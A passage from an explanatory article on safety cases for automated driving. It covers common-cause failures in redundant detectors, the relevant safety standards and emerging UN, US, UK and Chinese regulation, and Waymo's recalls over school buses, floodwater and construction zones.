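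Simulation can avoid this problem because engineers can cause 30,000 failures on purpose. The safety case must then also claim that the simulated drivers and vehicles react as real ones would.

### Common causes

Engineers can add the four shares even if the failures are related, but when they multiply probabilities, as they do whenever they rely on redundancy, the failures must be independent.

Suppose that once an hour the car meets an obstacle that it must detect to avoid harm. Its camera-based and lidar-based detectors each miss one such obstacle in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle with probability $10^{-4} \times 10^{-4}$, which gives $10^{-8}$ harmful events per hour. That fits within the share of $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$. If 1% of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, the rate rises to about $10^{-6}$, which is 40 times the share. The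 rate stays within the share only if no more than about one miss in 6,700 has a shared cause.

Shared causes of failure are common in cars. Fog degrades both cameras and lidar, and the two detectors may also share a clock, power supply or map. If developers trained two networks on the same recordings, both may fail on a type of vehicle missing from those recordings. Rain affects four subclaims in the table. It lengthens the braking distance (subclaim 4), changes how people drive (5), degrades the sensors (6) and takes the car outside its dry-road ODD (7). If a backup manoeuvre assumes dry-road braking, the rain that makes it necessary would also make it fail.

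Each detector misses an obstacle only about once in 10,000 hours, so road data can't realistically show that shared causes account for as few as one in 6,700 misses. Engineers have to trace what the two detectors share and separate what they can. They can also test both detectors together in fog or with one power supply cut. This evidence is much weaker than a measured rate, so a safety case that multiplies two small probabilities deserves more suspicion than one that adds them.

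### What the standards require

Five standards and specifications cover different parts of a safety case. UL 4600, from the US safety organisation UL, is the only one built entirely around the safety case. The other four come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

| Document | Subject | What the case has to show | Main rows in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products as a whole | The argument covers a long list of topics or justifies each omission | Top claim, 1 |
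| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | Engineers rated each hazard and met the requirements for its rating | 2, 4 |
| ISO 21448 | Harm that occurs without any fault | The remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios is acceptable | 1, 5, 6 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Machine-learned components | The component meets its safety requirements, and its data are suitable | 5, 6 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4 | Design, testing and operation together make the system safe | Top claim, 7 |

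ISO 26262 rates hazards from A to D by severity, exposure and how easily a driver could prevent harm. For the highest rating, D, one of its targets for random hardware failures is fewer than $10^{-8}$ per hour. It sets no such rate for software, because a software error occurs every time the same conditions arise. ISO 26262 also lets engineers split a strict requirement between two components if they can show that the components are sufficiently independent. This suits a filtered planner, in which the filter can be held to the strict requirement and the network to a lighter one. The safety case must then formally include an analysis of causes that could make both fail.

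ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a working sensor cannot see through fog. Engineers look for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour and try to reduce the number of known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Uber's crash in Tempe was largely a failure of this type, because the software worked as written.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for training and test data and for monitoring after release. In a projected planner, these apply most heavily to the networks that detect obstacles and forecast movement. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, as well as measurements in service that show whether each important claim is still true. It does not set a pass mark such as $10^{-7}$, so developers must choose and defend their own target.

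### Where the rules stand

The United Nations has moved towards the same approach. Its Economic Commission for Europe adopted a Global Technical Regulation for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). The January draft required such a system to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Manufacturers must document a safety case. Their safety management must also pass audits, and their simulators must meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). In March, Japan's representative told a UN session that the drafts rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests, according to minutes collected by GlobalAutoRegs.

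The regulation is not directly binding. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country must implement it through its own rulemaking.

A second text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, covers countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including the UK but not the US or China. The United Nations (2026) notified these countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft will become law at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a guidance document that covers the structure of a safety case went to the UN's November session.

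In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly by investigating defects and overseeing recalls. A paper NHTSA submitted to the UN working group in October 2026 lists a safety case only as a potential chapter, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Other potential chapters cover remote assistance and work zones.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

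China is preparing a mandatory national standard. Wang's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) reports that drafting had finished by June 2026 and the text was going through approval. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) describes more detailed requirements than the UN's for Level 3, where a driver must be ready to take over, and Level 4, where no driver is needed within the ODD. In *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代*, an interview published by 新闻眼 (2026), Li Jun, an engineer at Tsinghua University, said he expected the standard to take effect in July 2027 and to make safety reports after release a legal duty. He described a shift from satisfying clauses to proving safety. Companies will have to explain why the car is safe in its ODD, what that conclusion depends on and what risk remains.

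### What companies disclose

Waymo and NVIDIA have both described a separate component that judges the planner's trajectories. Waymo says its component, the AI-based layer described earlier, checks every proposed trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws", using techniques such as reinforcement learning.

Physical limits can be simple enough to verify, but many traffic laws require a judgement about the scene, so Waymo's use of learned components is understandable. Those components need the same kind of evidence as the networks in subclaims 5 and 6. If they share sensors or training data with the main software, they may make the same mistakes.

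NVIDIA's design runs a conventional planner, the "classical stack", alongside a "reasoning stack" based on its Alpamayo models. An arbitration layer evaluates both planners' trajectories in real time and selects one, according to a sponsored conference report, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). If the arbiter accepted only trajectories that satisfy verified limits, and the classical stack could always supply one, the design would work like Simplex. But a selector cannot repair a trajectory as a projection can, so it has only unsafe trajectories to choose from if both planners overlook the same pedestrian.

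Neither description is detailed enough for an outsider to fill in the table. Outsiders can't see which limits Waymo's layer enforces, what error bounds it assumes, or which parts of the software it shares with the planner. They don't know how often it intervenes, how many of those interventions are mistaken, or how many dangerous trajectories it lets through. For NVIDIA's arbiter, they would need to know how it chooses between the two trajectories and what happens when neither is acceptable.

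Outsiders can examine crash records, which test the top claim directly. Across 200 million miles, these records are good evidence about common types of crash but poor evidence about rare ones, and they don't show which assumption the next software release might break. Recall filings are more useful for that, because the company has to explain what went wrong.

### Stopped school buses as a test of the rules

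US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. The rule is simple and every driver is supposed to know it, so it is a fair test of whether a company's encoded rules are complete.

From September 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its signals were still active. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software also had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting, the software could classify it as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle and make the car drive on.

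Both rules are sensible and both were in the software, but it had no order of priority between them, which is one of the defeaters for subclaim 1. The rule about priority vehicles had been there for some time without causing this behaviour. A release on 20 August 2025 then changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and it began to infer in these encounters that the car was in the way. A safety case based on the assumption that the new predictor was equivalent to the old one would not have revealed the problem.

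Waymo has not said that it uses projection, but a projected planner would handle this conflict differently. Engineers could encode the school-bus rule as a limit, using an imaginary obstacle beside the bus, and leave courtesy towards priority vehicles to the planner. The projection would then hold the car still whatever the planner proposed. If both rules were limits, one would require the car to stay and the other to move, so the permitted set would be empty. Engineers could find this conflict during design by checking for empty sets.

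The projection would not help if another component removed the limit too early. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, after the recall, that shows how this can happen. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The safety case for a car that uses remote assistants therefore needs a claim about how often they are wrong, and the car needs a rule for what to do when an answer conflicts with its camera data.

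Five other vehicles passed that bus while it was stopped. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers do this before deciding on the December recall. That comparison is relevant to risk, but the UN benchmark is a competent and careful driver, who would have waited.

The software fix reached all affected cars by 17 November 2025. In a letter published by NHTSA, Austin's school district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of those cars may not have received the update yet. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete. Delayed updates cannot explain those incidents.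 The query will examine what caused them and whether the fix was adequate.

Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The total number of incidents is not public (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*), so outsiders can't calculate whether the rate has fallen.

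They can roughly estimate the violation rate before the fix. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the defect between 25 September and 14 November 2025. At two million miles per week and 20 mph, that is about one citation per 60,000 hours, or $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour. None of these incidents led to a collision, but if more than one in 170 had caused harm, this defect alone would have exceeded the entire invented budget of $10^{-7}$ per hour, in which subclaim 1 had no share. The true rate was probably higher, because not every violation leads to a citation.

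Two other Waymo recalls also concern how the software responded to a hazard. In April 2026, an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for a lane that might be impassable. As an interim remedy, Waymo protected subclaim 1 in the table by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) in subclaim 7 to exclude more places and weather conditions.

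The other recall followed at least 13 incidents in April and May 2026 in which cars entered motorway construction zones, seven of them on one day in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to detect the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had updated the software, which now gives construction zones higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one.
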